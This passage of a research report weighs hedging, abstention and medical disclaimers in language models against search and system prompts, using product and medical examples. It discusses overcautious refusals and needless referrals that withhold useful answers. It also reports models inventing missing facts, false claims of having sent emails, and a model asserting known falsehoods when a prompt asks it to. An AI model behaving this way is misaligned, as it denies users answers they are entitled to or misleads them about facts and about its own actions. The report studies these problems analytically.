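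Training a model to hedge on a whole category pushes it to generalise by topic, because within the category it hedges whether or not it knows the answer. Kang and colleagues' random labels similarly taught a model to abstain regardless of what it knew. The hedging may therefore spread more readily to neighbouring topics, such as washing machines, than to obscure facts in general. Hedging about washing machines would be useful if the model is equally unreliable about them.

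To teach the model to hedge usefully outside the category, the developer could add questions on other subjects, with hedges only for those the model fails. The model would then have to learn to hedge on any question about dishwashers, but on other subjects only when it doesn't know the answer. This risks static conflict, because the model may represent a question about a famous dishwasher much like one about a famous oven, even though the first calls for a hedge and the second for an answer. None of these experiments tested such a mixture.

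## How well do these responses work in deployed models, and for their readers?

The experiments on spread mostly used small open models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. Commercial models go through many more rounds of training, mostly for other purposes, and any round can make a model more or less likely to abstain. Tests of finished models measure the combined effect but seldom show which round caused it. A few studies also examine how readers respond to hedged answers.

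### Questions that call for abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer outright. It sorts these into six kinds, illustrated here with questions about dishwashers.

| Kind | What stands in the way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | How many dishwashers will people own in 2100? |
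| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Why does the D410 wash without water? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | What does the D410 cost now? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Is the D410 a handsome machine? |
| Underspecified context | A necessary fact is missing | My D410 uses 0.9 kWh per load. What did last month's loads cost me? |
| Underspecified intent | The request itself is unclear | How long is the D410? (The machine, its hose or its cycle?) |

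The question about the D410's delay timer fits none of these well, because the manufacturer knows the answer and the question is clear. Price questions fit the stale kind, which the researchers tested with FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts. They counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed since the models' latest training cutoff. Models that were more accurate on the other FreshQA questions tended to abstain less on the unanswerable ones. So a developer can't assume that a more knowledgeable model will be more careful about prices.

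Kirichenko and colleagues count any reply as an abstention if it admits a lack of knowledge, adds caveats or points out what it cannot answer, so hedges qualify as well as refusals. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 88 percent of a sample. The main measure is *recall*, the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set. Model size made almost no difference, with the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstaining about as well as the 8-billion-parameter version.

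### What reasoning training does to abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues tested how each stage of training affects abstention in the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO) both tended to improve abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, worsened abstention, probably because its automatic checks reward guessing.

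The researchers then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, which reasoning training concentrates on. The researchers had deleted the information needed to solve these questions, but the reasoning models often invented it and solved the resulting problem. When the researchers let one of the reasoning models reason for longer, from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it got more of the answerable questions right, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

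The models' intermediate steps often contained doubts that the final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concluded that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones to some extent, but fail to abstain in their answers.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, produced the effect deliberately and then tried to reverse it. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. After this training, the models declined 0 to 16 percent of unanswerable questions, depending on the model and the test.

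They then repeated the training with 10 percent of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, for instance by deleting a number needed for the solution. The table gives percentages after ordinary training and then after training that included the unanswerable problems.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
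|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) correct | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| Competition problems (AMC 2023) correct | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

Training on a fairly small amount of data made the three larger models abstain again. Their accuracy fell slightly on easy problems and by as much as 10 points on hard ones, though the hard test has only 40 problems. Faulty training data may explain part of the drop. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and found that about 13 percent did not meet their standard, and some may still have been solvable.

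The result for factual questions is impressive because all the unanswerable training examples were mathematical, but a model that had learned to decline every factual question would do equally well. The factual test asks questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, and the main results include no factual questions that the models could have answered.

Like the reward in *Abstain-R1*, this reward would encourage the model to guess about the D410's timer, because that question has an answer. A developer could avoid this by marking every question about a product's features as one to decline, which would turn the method into a category rule.

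### Fewer errors, or fewer answers?

A model can make fewer errors because it knows more, because it is better at choosing which questions to answer, or because it answers less often. Published figures can make these causes hard to tell apart. Jackson and colleagues give each model in AA-Omniscience a *hallucination rate*, its wrong answers as a share of all the questions it did not get right. When they published the test in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26 percent and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a rate of 81 percent, which makes Haiku look about three times as reliable.

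The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly also depends on its accuracy. GPT-5 got 39 percent of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 81 percent of the other 61 percent, which is 49 percent of all questions. The same calculation for four models gives the following results per 100 questions. Partly correct answers are in the same column as abstentions because the published figures don't separate them.

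| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Correct as a share of right and wrong answers | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 54% | 5 | −58 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 50% | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 44% | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 42% | −6 | −50 |

When Haiku did answer, it was right about as often as GPT-5. If GPT-5 had withheld answers at random until it answered as few questions as Haiku, it would have got about 17 right and 21 wrong, almost exactly Haiku's result. Haiku's error rate was therefore lower because it answered far fewer questions.

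Haiku's choice of which questions to answer may still have been better than random. It is a smaller model and probably has less factual knowledge, so its accuracy might have been well below 42 percent if it had answered everything. To judge its self-knowledge, one would need to make it answer every question and check whether it got most of the ones it had declined wrong.

Haiku gave 23 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than GPT-5 and about 28 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice for users if a wrong answer does more than about 0.83 times as much harm as a correct one does good. At λ = 3, Haiku has the best score of the four models, but declining every question would score 0, which is higher than any of them. The questions are deliberately hard, so the models would probably score higher on users' own questions. Readers can make the same comparison for any two models with published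 accuracy and hallucination rates.

### Medical disclaimers as a category hedge

For many years, chatbots have attached warnings to medical answers, such as a statement that they are not doctors. These work like a category hedge, because the topic triggers them whether or not the particular answer is wrong. Developers probably have mixed motives for them, which may include concern about the model's errors, harm to patients or legal liability. But researchers have counted these warnings in many models, which gives them a rare chance to track a default over time.

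Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions, three times each, to 17 language models released between 2022 and 2025. The questions came from common internet searches, with 100 on each of five topics, such as emergencies and drug interactions. The researchers counted a disclaimer only if it described the model's own limits, for instance that it was an AI or was not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor did not count.

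By this definition, 26.3 percent of answers from the 2022 model had a disclaimer. The average was 12.4 percent for models from 2023, 7.5 percent for those from 2024 and 0.97 percent for those from 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one. A journal version appeared later in 2025 as *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*.

The decline is large, but much of its year-by-year pattern comes from a few models. The 2022 figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2 percent of its answers, while the other eight models from that year averaged about 1.3 percent, assuming all nine had equal weight. Most developers' models had therefore nearly stopped giving these disclaimers a year before the overall average suggests.

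Sharma and colleagues also showed models mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They report that the share of responses to these images with disclaimers fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, still gave disclaimers for 68.8 percent of chest X-rays and about 26 percent of the other images. If the four models were weighted equally, their average would be about 10 percent. Disclaimers still became less common, but probably by less than reported.

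How often models gave disclaimers did not closely match how dangerous a factual error would be. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 percent of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a misremembered fact could injure someone. With images, however, models gave more disclaimers for signs of serious disease than for normal results.

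### Why the disclaimers disappeared

The study cannot show why disclaimers became rarer. Sharma and colleagues point out that companies don't publish how their models' safety features work, so outsiders can't link the decline to particular changes. Developers may have removed the disclaimers on purpose because users found them tiresome. Human raters may have preferred answers without them, as they did with other expressions of uncertainty. Or the disclaimers may have become less common as a side effect of training for something else.

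Across the image tests, models with more accurate diagnoses gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation doesn't establish why, because accuracy and disclaimer rates both changed over time. Developers may have dropped the warnings as the models improved, or the decline may be due to one of the many other ways newer models tend to differ from older ones.

The researchers also tested every model in early 2025, through developer interfaces. The results therefore compare models available then and don't record what chatbot users saw in 2022. A company can also put a warning on the page instead of in the model's answer, and a count of disclaimers in the model's text wouldn't measure how that warning is displayed. Google has said that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, tell people when it is important to seek expert advice. Gregory criticised how the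 company displayed these warnings in a report for the Guardian, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*.

### "I'm not a doctor" and "see a doctor"

Other studies give a very different impression because they measure different things. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, sent 227 real patients' descriptions of undiagnosed symptoms to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97 percent advised seeing a medical professional at least under some conditions. Grok 3 was tested in both studies. None of its answers in the first stated the model's own limits, but 89 percent of its answers in the second plainly told the patient to see a doctor or to see one urgently.

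The models still gave cautious medical answers, even though disclaimers had nearly vanished. Referrals may have replaced disclaimers, but Reis did not test older models, which could have given just as many referrals. The questions also differed, and a person who describes a new symptom has more reason to see a doctor than one who types a general question into a search engine.

Referrals can be more useful than disclaimers because they can vary with the case. A doctor and a psychologist had rated the urgency of each patient's problem, and all four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent problems. Only 4 of the 160 answers to urgent cases lacked a plain referral. But three of the four models also referred the patient to a doctor in most answers to low-urgency cases, although the raters thought online advice was enough to begin with.

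*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit that includes models from 2026, collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about 19 mental health cases. Each case came in three versions, from a clinician, a family member and the patient. Overall, 85 percent of answers recommended consulting a professional, and 11 percent stated that the model was not a doctor or was not qualified. The table gives both rates for selected models on the patient versions.

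| Model | States that it isn't a doctor or isn't qualified (%) | Advises seeing a professional (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 95 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1 | 93 |
| Grok 4.3 | 56 | 98 |
| Grok 4.6 | 40 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 91 | 99 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 | 100 |

Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across developers or generations. Disclaimers almost vanished between these two Gemini models. They stayed rare in Claude and common in Grok, though Grok's predecessor had given none in Sharma and colleagues' test. The steady decline up to 2025 did not continue everywhere, at least for mental health.

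Studies can find very different disclaimer rates for the same model. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's mental health answers, while the newer audit found them in no more than 24 percent for any of its three groups of askers. Both studies looked for statements that the model was not qualified, so the difference probably comes mostly from the questions. For GPT-4o, Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in only 1 to 2 percent of answers about chest X-rays by late 2024, while *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found them in 96.9 percent of answers about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy.

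The frequency of disclaimers can also vary with the kind of input. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which concerns low back pain, disclaimers appeared in 82.8 percent of answers to written questions and 28 percent of answers about images. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, refusals to recommend a remedy clustered by date and by chatbot, which suggests that software changes mattered more than the patient's complaint. To track a default over time, a developer would have to ask the same questions, use the same definition and access the model in the same way.

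How often models gave these warnings also depended on who was asking. They advised seeing a professional in 95 percent of answers to patients and family members but 66 percent of answers to clinicians, for whom the advice is often pointless. A good default should work this way, but the models inferred the asker's profession from the style of the question and phrases like "this patient", which anyone can imitate.

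### What readers do with a hedge

The wording of a hedge can strongly affect whether people use the answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which also found a bias against uncertainty in preference data, Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on answers that began with various phrases. Some of their results follow.

| Opening of the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
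| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases could be due to chance. The difference between the unsure and the confident phrases is far too large to be due to chance.

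These figures suggest that a hedged guess is of little use to the reader. In the invented test of dishwasher questions, the model got 54 of every 100 feature questions right. If readers responded to its answers as people did in this experiment, they would rely on about 48 correct answers and 40 wrong ones when the answers began with "I'm sure it's", but only about two of each when they began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The hedge would prevent nearly all of the harm but also lose nearly all of the benefit. When every answer in a category has the same hedge, the useful parts of the reply are likely to be the general information and the pointer to the manual, which is a reason to leave the guess out.

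Hedges can be more useful if they vary with the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people's confidence in three models' answers was a poorer guide to accuracy than the models' own confidence. The gap narrowed when the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the researchers got this result by selecting matching explanations from an experiment they had already run, which is weaker evidence than a new experiment showing people only those explanations.

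A category hedge cannot help readers tell right answers from wrong ones within its category, because it sounds the same for both. It can still show them which categories the model is less reliable on, for example that it is less reliable about a machine's features than about how to clean a filter.

General disclaimers seem to have weaker and less consistent effects than an explicit "I'm not sure". In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Seven included a disclaimer, which made people more willing to seek a second opinion only in some scenarios. Tone also had little effect, since people generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative.

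Participants noticed many errors, and their trust was about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was inaccurate. But between 11 and 36 percent of them agreed that a given piece of inaccurate advice was accurate. The worst result was for a headache with disturbed vision, which can be a sign of a serious condition.

Denecke and Gabarron's study cannot isolate the effect of a disclaimer because it did not compare the same answer with and without one. The 15 conversations differed in accuracy, tone and wording all at once. Denecke and Gabarron also judged the advice's accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review. Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they would do when ill.

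Earlier findings on disclaimers are mixed. Reis cites one study in which disclaimers alone had little effect on how people saw the content, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. The type of disclaimer may explain the difference, because "AI can make mistakes" gives the reader much less to act on than a warning about a particular symptom. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment, tested a related kind of label and found that people trusted advice more when it was attributed to a nurse than to an AI, but that whether the advice seemed intuitive had a larger effect. If disclaimers work similarly, readers may ignore them when a wrong answer is plausible, like the invented 24-hour timer.

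A disclaimer can also accompany a false statement without correcting it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2023) examined answers in which chatbots agreed with false health claims. About a quarter of these answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and a third from Bing Copilot, also told the user to consult a medical professional. Those chatbots are now out of date, but the problem applies to any default. A reply that invents a timer and then rightly recommends the manual still misleads anyone who doesn't check it.

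### The costs to users

The first drawback of a hedge or refusal is that the reader loses an answer. This is the best measured of the drawbacks, since researchers can count how many correct answers training removes, as they have with over-refusal. The loss is harder to measure in open-ended advice, where a cautious answer may be accurate but leave out what the user needed.

Lisdexamfetamine is the only medicine approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked models what they would recommend for the disorder, the models suggested lisdexamfetamine in 92 percent of answers to clinicians, 36 percent of answers to family members and 18 percent of answers to patients. When asked specifically about medicines, they recommended it in 79 percent of answers to patients. The models therefore had the information but seldom gave it to patients who didn't know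 to ask. This may sometimes be reasonable, since patients can't prescribe the medicine for themselves, and the researchers deliberately did not define a correct answer. But patients whose answer omitted the medicine couldn't tell from that answer that it had been left out.

Some patients complain when a model hedges or declines to answer. Patients in *More than Decision Support* (2026) kept diaries of how they used language models during an illness. One wanted advice on care at home, but the model "kept telling me to see a doctor right away". Another received long analyses that never reached a clear conclusion. These individual complaints don't show how common the problem is.

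Separate scores would make this drawback easier to track. *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers, rates *deflection*, or how far a reply avoids the question, separately from the number and prominence of its disclaimers. An answer can therefore do badly on one and well on the other. A developer could rate the dishwasher hedge the same way, to check that shortening the caveats doesn't also remove the general information about timers.

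A second drawback is the time that users spend checking. None of these studies timed readers or recorded whether they looked anything up. Reis suggests that cautious referrals may lead to unnecessary medical visits, but the study examined only the models' answers.

The checking time needed to catch one error depends on the category. As a rough calculation, if it takes three minutes to find a fact in a manual and users check every hedged answer, 100 checks take 300 minutes. In a category where 46 percent of the model's answers would be wrong, those checks catch 46 errors, or one about every 6.5 minutes. In a category where only 2 percent would be wrong, they catch two, or one every 150 minutes. Hedging on questions about how timers work would therefore waste most of the time users spent checking.

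The third drawback is that users may ignore warnings that appear everywhere. Even an attentive reader learns almost nothing about a particular answer from a warning that comes with nearly all of them. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are wrong. If a warning appears on 97 percent of both the right and the wrong answers, an answer with a warning still has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The warning is worth heeding if it instead appears on 80 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones, because an answer with a warning then has a 47 percent chance of being wrong.

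These studies did not measure whether people grow used to hedges and stop responding to them. Denecke and Gabarron's participants saw 15 conversations in a fixed order, so any change in their responses could have come from fatigue, practice or the conversations themselves. A better experiment would show people many answers in random order, vary how many have hedges, and record whether the same hedge has less effect on people who have seen it more often.

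## When is an instruction or a lookup better than a trained refusal?

When the model hedges about the Calder D410, the user goes without an answer that the manufacturer has already published. A developer who can get the manual could put the dishwasher's features in the *system prompt*, the text that comes before every conversation, or use *retrieval*, which lets the model search current documents before it answers. The developer could also use the system prompt to tell the model to decline questions about those features, or add a separate filter that recognises product questions and sends a stock reply. None of these requires retraining the model, though training can make retrieval work better.

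### Anthropic's instructions about its own products

Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude chatbot, including instructions for handling questions about its own products. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German edition of Anthropic's page, gives the 1 September version of the prompt in English. The prompt lists current models, the apps and tools for using them, and settings that users can change. It then states that "Claude's product knowledge ends here" and that details may have changed. If a user asks about message limits, costs or how to do something in the app, the model should say it doesn't know and name the support page.

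This is a written category rule for a subject on which a model's information is likely to be out of date.

The rule was nearly the same in Anthropic's 2025 prompts for Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but the text around it has changed more. Under the Opus 4.1 prompt, Claude was to point users who asked about Claude Code, a programming tool, to its documentation. In the prompts for the two later models, this became an instruction to try checking the documentation before giving any guidance.

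The 2025 prompts, as late as the Opus 4.5 prompt of 24 November, also contained the sentence "There are no other Anthropic products." By 18 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), a warning that details may have changed since the last edit had replaced it. The new version also listed Cowork, a desktop tool missing from the old one. If asked about Cowork under the November wording, the model would probably have denied that it existed. An instruction meant to stop a model from making things up can therefore cause a confident error once it is out of date.

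These prompts show what Anthropic instructs the model to do, but not what it trained the model to do. Claude may have learned in training to decline questions about message limits, so that the prompt only reinforces what it learned, or it may invent limits whenever the prompt is missing. One could test this by asking the same questions through the API, which software developers use to reach the model directly. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API.

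The software developer Simon Willison tried something similar in 2025, when he asked Claude Opus 4 through the API which model it was. It replied, vaguely but not falsely, that it was Claude, made by Anthropic. It did not name the version, which the chatbot's prompt would have supplied. This was a single question about the model's identity, so it is weak evidence of how the model would answer a question about message limits.

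The published prompts are also incomplete. For each current model, Anthropic publishes one version that it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but none of the versions it uses with search turned on.

The main advantage of a prompt is that it is quick to change. Claude Opus 4.7 has reliable knowledge only up to January 2026. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) shows that the model's 30 October prompt listed Claude Fable 5.1 among the latest models and its 9 November prompt listed Fable 5.2 instead, a change that only required editing text. This works for a short list of products, but a retailer with 20,000 products would have millions of words of specifications, far too many to put before every conversation.

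Prompt writers can also make mistakes. According to the Fable 5.1 prompt, Claude can search web pages about Claude Tag, a tool for Slack, but the next paragraph states that Claude has no access to documentation. A model may also repeat false statements in its prompt. If the prompt contains last month's price, the model has no reason to doubt it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, was more likely than recent Claude models, in at least some circumstances, to follow system prompts that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false.

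### Restricting a model to chosen topics

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared instructions, training and a filter on the same task. They wanted a model to perform a few permitted kinds of task and refuse everything else, as a company might want of a shopping assistant that people keep asking for computer code. They tried six methods:

- *System prompt*: an instruction to answer only requests on the permitted topics.
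- *Supervised fine-tuning*: training on correct answers to permitted requests and "I cannot answer that" for others.
- *DPO*: training on pairs in which the correct answer beats the refusal for permitted requests, and the reverse for others.
- *Circuit Breakers*: training that changes the model's internal activity on forbidden requests until it no longer resembles the original, while keeping it steady on permitted ones.
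- *Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers*: both kinds of training in succession.
- *Probe*: a small separate network that reads the unmodified model's internal activity and decides whether to let it answer.

The table shows the percentage of requests refused by Mistral 7B, a small open model, in two experiments. In one, the researchers permitted language tasks, such as summarising, and used mathematics and programming as the examples to refuse. In the other, they swapped the two groups. They also tested subject-knowledge questions and everyday requests, such as recipes. Neither kind appeared in training, and the model should refuse them in both experiments.

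| Method | Language permitted: permitted tasks | Language permitted: forbidden tasks from training | Language permitted: new kinds | Maths and code permitted: permitted tasks | Maths and code permitted: forbidden tasks from training | Maths and code permitted: new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10 | 70 | 42 | 16 | 33 | 28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 95 | 28 | 0 | 99 | 52 |
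| DPO | 1 | 100 | 54 | 1 | 100 | 78 |
| Circuit Breakers | 10 | 100 | 79 | 16 | 100 | 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7 | 100 | 54 | 26 | 100 | 64 |
| Probe | 19 | 100 | 91 | 4 | 100 | 93 |

The system prompt alone worked poorly, but newer models probably follow such instructions better. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that earlier models had interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, while the new one took them literally. It warned that prompts written for earlier models could therefore produce unexpected results. Developers who rely on a prompt should retest it with each new model.

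Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to refuse the forbidden tasks it saw in training, and the model almost never refused permitted ones. The training was much less reliable on new kinds of request. This was a failure for Yunis and colleagues, because they wanted the model to refuse everything outside a small permitted area. With the dishwasher default, the model should instead hedge on one small category and answer nearly everything else. Refusing only requests similar to the training examples is mostly an advantage there, although the model may then fail to hedge on product questions unlike any it was trained on, such as questions about warranties.

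These results don't isolate the effect of training on new kinds of request. Every method kept the system prompt, which told the model to refuse other topics and on its own produced refusal rates of 42 and 28 percent on new kinds of request. The results on new kinds of request also varied a lot and come from only two collections. For fine-tuning with mathematics and programming permitted, the paper reports 52 percent, plus or minus 25 points.

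Because the study kept the prompt, it also can't show whether trained refusals persist without it. This matters if the refusals are meant to be a default that still works when other companies use the model through the API. In that case, the model's developer should include examples without the prompt in training and also test the model without it.

The probe and Circuit Breakers were best at refusing new kinds of request, but both refused more of the permitted ones than fine-tuning did. Circuit Breakers works by disrupting the model's output on forbidden requests, so it is a bad way to produce a hedge that explains what most dishwashers do and recommends the manual. It was also hard to tune, and a few more training steps could change the results greatly. A probe could trigger a carefully written stock reply instead, but it adds a step to every question and worked poorly with smaller models.

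Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless the examples of what to refuse lack variety. Most of the methods worked well with as few as 128 examples. They could restrict a model to a narrow task, such as summarizing news but not other texts. A developer could probably separate questions about a machine's features from questions about its care in the same way.

### How accurate are product answers that use search?

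Refusing the right questions still leaves the user without an answer, which retrieval can supply if it is accurate enough. Figures on how well models answer product questions from memory are hard to find, but OpenAI has tested its models with web search. *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a feature that searches the web for several minutes and writes a buyer's guide. OpenAI tested it on difficult requests with many requirements, such as a price limit, a colour and a material, and measured *product accuracy*, the percentage of products in each response that met the user's requirements.

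ChatGPT's shopping research feature scored 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for GPT-5-Thinking, 52 percent for GPT-5-Thinking-mini and 37 percent for ordinary ChatGPT Search, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI turns ChatGPT into a shopping agent that researches and compares products*. About a third of the products recommended by even the best system failed to meet the user's requirements.

A question about one feature should be easier. If a system checks four requirements and is right about each 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it is right about all four only 66 percent of the time. A score of 64 percent is therefore compatible with much higher accuracy on a single question, such as whether the D410 has a delay timer. OpenAI recommends an ordinary ChatGPT response for confirming a feature, but these figures don't show how accurate such responses are. They also come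 from OpenAI's test of its own products, and the models have since been replaced, so independent tests of current systems would be more useful.

OpenAI warns that its shopping research feature may get details such as price and availability wrong, and encourages users to check the merchant's site. A developer might train the same kind of hedge into a model without search.

Searching can go wrong in several ways. The model may open the page for the D412 instead of the D410, as systems that search shop catalogues sometimes do. It may find an old page or misread the right one. If the page doesn't mention a timer, the model may invent one and include a link that makes the claim look well supported.

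### What a wrong answer can cost

In November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a wrong answer of this kind about the airline's own terms. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family, and the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not allow such claims after travel. Its policy was on a page that the chatbot linked to in the same reply.

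Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

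The sum was small, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to every customer who asks. Although the decision does not bind other courts, it shows that a link to the right document may not protect a company from liability if the chatbot's reply contradicts that document. The case doesn't show which remedy would have prevented the error, because the airline did not explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked.

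### Choosing a remedy

The table compares the four remedies for product questions.

| Remedy | What it needs | What to do when a product changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained default | Questions inside and outside the category, example replies, comparisons and a training run | Usually nothing, if the reply contains no product facts | It withholds correct answers, spreads to other questions or weakens after later training |
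| System prompt | A short text and a model that follows it | Edit the text | It is missing in direct API use, contains outdated facts, or the model ignores it |
| Retrieval | Current documents and a search tool | Update the documents | The model finds the wrong page, misreads it or fills a gap in it |
| Separate filter | Labelled questions and an extra step for each new one | Edit the stock reply if it contains product facts | It blocks questions the model could answer or misses unusual wordings |

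A trained hedge takes less work to maintain than it may seem. "I can't confirm this, but it will be in the manual" is still a good reply after the maker changes the timer or cuts the price. The developer needs to change the hedge only when the model's situation changes, for example when it gains access to a catalogue. Even then, refusal tokens could make retraining unnecessary.

If Calder runs its own shopping assistant, retrieval is the natural choice because the company has the documents and can correct them. A prompt suits a company with a few products and a short list of facts, as in Anthropic's case. A trained default is most useful in a general-purpose model, because its developer can't list every product and many companies and individuals will use the model through the API without writing any instruction about products. The same default would be a nuisance to a retailer that supplies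 its own catalogue, unless the model also learned not to hedge when the specification is in its context.

### Searching instead of declining

A model can treat the same kind of question differently depending on whether it can search. For questions about events after the model's training, Anthropic's 2025 prompts instructed Haiku 4.5 to admit that it couldn't know and suggest turning on web search. They instructed Sonnet 4.5 to use the search tool, and to do so without asking permission for current news.

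Later prompts extend the idea. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) highlights a new instruction to use a tool, if one could supply the missing information, before asking the user. Another instruction lets the model say it lacks access to something only after looking for a suitable tool.

The November 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 applies a similar rule to doses of children's over-the-counter medicines. If search is available, the model should find the product's label and check it against an official copy. It should now decline only if search is unavailable or it can't find the label. In that case, it should give no number from memory and refer the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

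Anthropic may do the same for questions about its own products. An unofficial copy of its prompts, posted on a text-comparison site as *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, includes an instruction to search the company's documentation when users ask about topics such as message limits. If the copy is genuine, which is unconfirmed, the model searches in some chats for answers to questions that it meets with "I don't know" in others.

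All of these are instructions, and none comes with figures on how well the model follows it. For shopping research, however, OpenAI trained GPT-5-Thinking-mini further with reinforcement learning on shopping tasks, and product accuracy rose from 52 to 64 percent. This suggests that training can improve how a model searches, but it doesn't show that learned caution can trigger a search, because the user starts shopping research by tapping a button.

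To train this for dishwashers, a developer could collect comparisons in three situations:

- Without a search tool, the hedge ranks first.
- With a search tool, a reply that begins by looking up the D410 ranks above the hedge.
- After a search that finds nothing about the timer, the hedge ranks first again, and an invented answer ranks last.

A model trained only on examples without a search tool may go on hedging when it could search, and one trained only on examples with a search tool may claim to have searched when it has no tool, much as early versions of ChatGPT claimed to have sent emails. With refusal tokens, the developer could instead have the system start a search whenever the refusal token's probability passes the threshold, though Jain and colleagues did not test this.

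Whether to search depends on how accurate the result will be. Suppose again that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −λ and a useful hedge h. Let s be the chance that an answer based on a search is correct, and c the cost of the search in time and money. Searching then scores better than hedging when

s > (λ + h + c)/(1 + λ)

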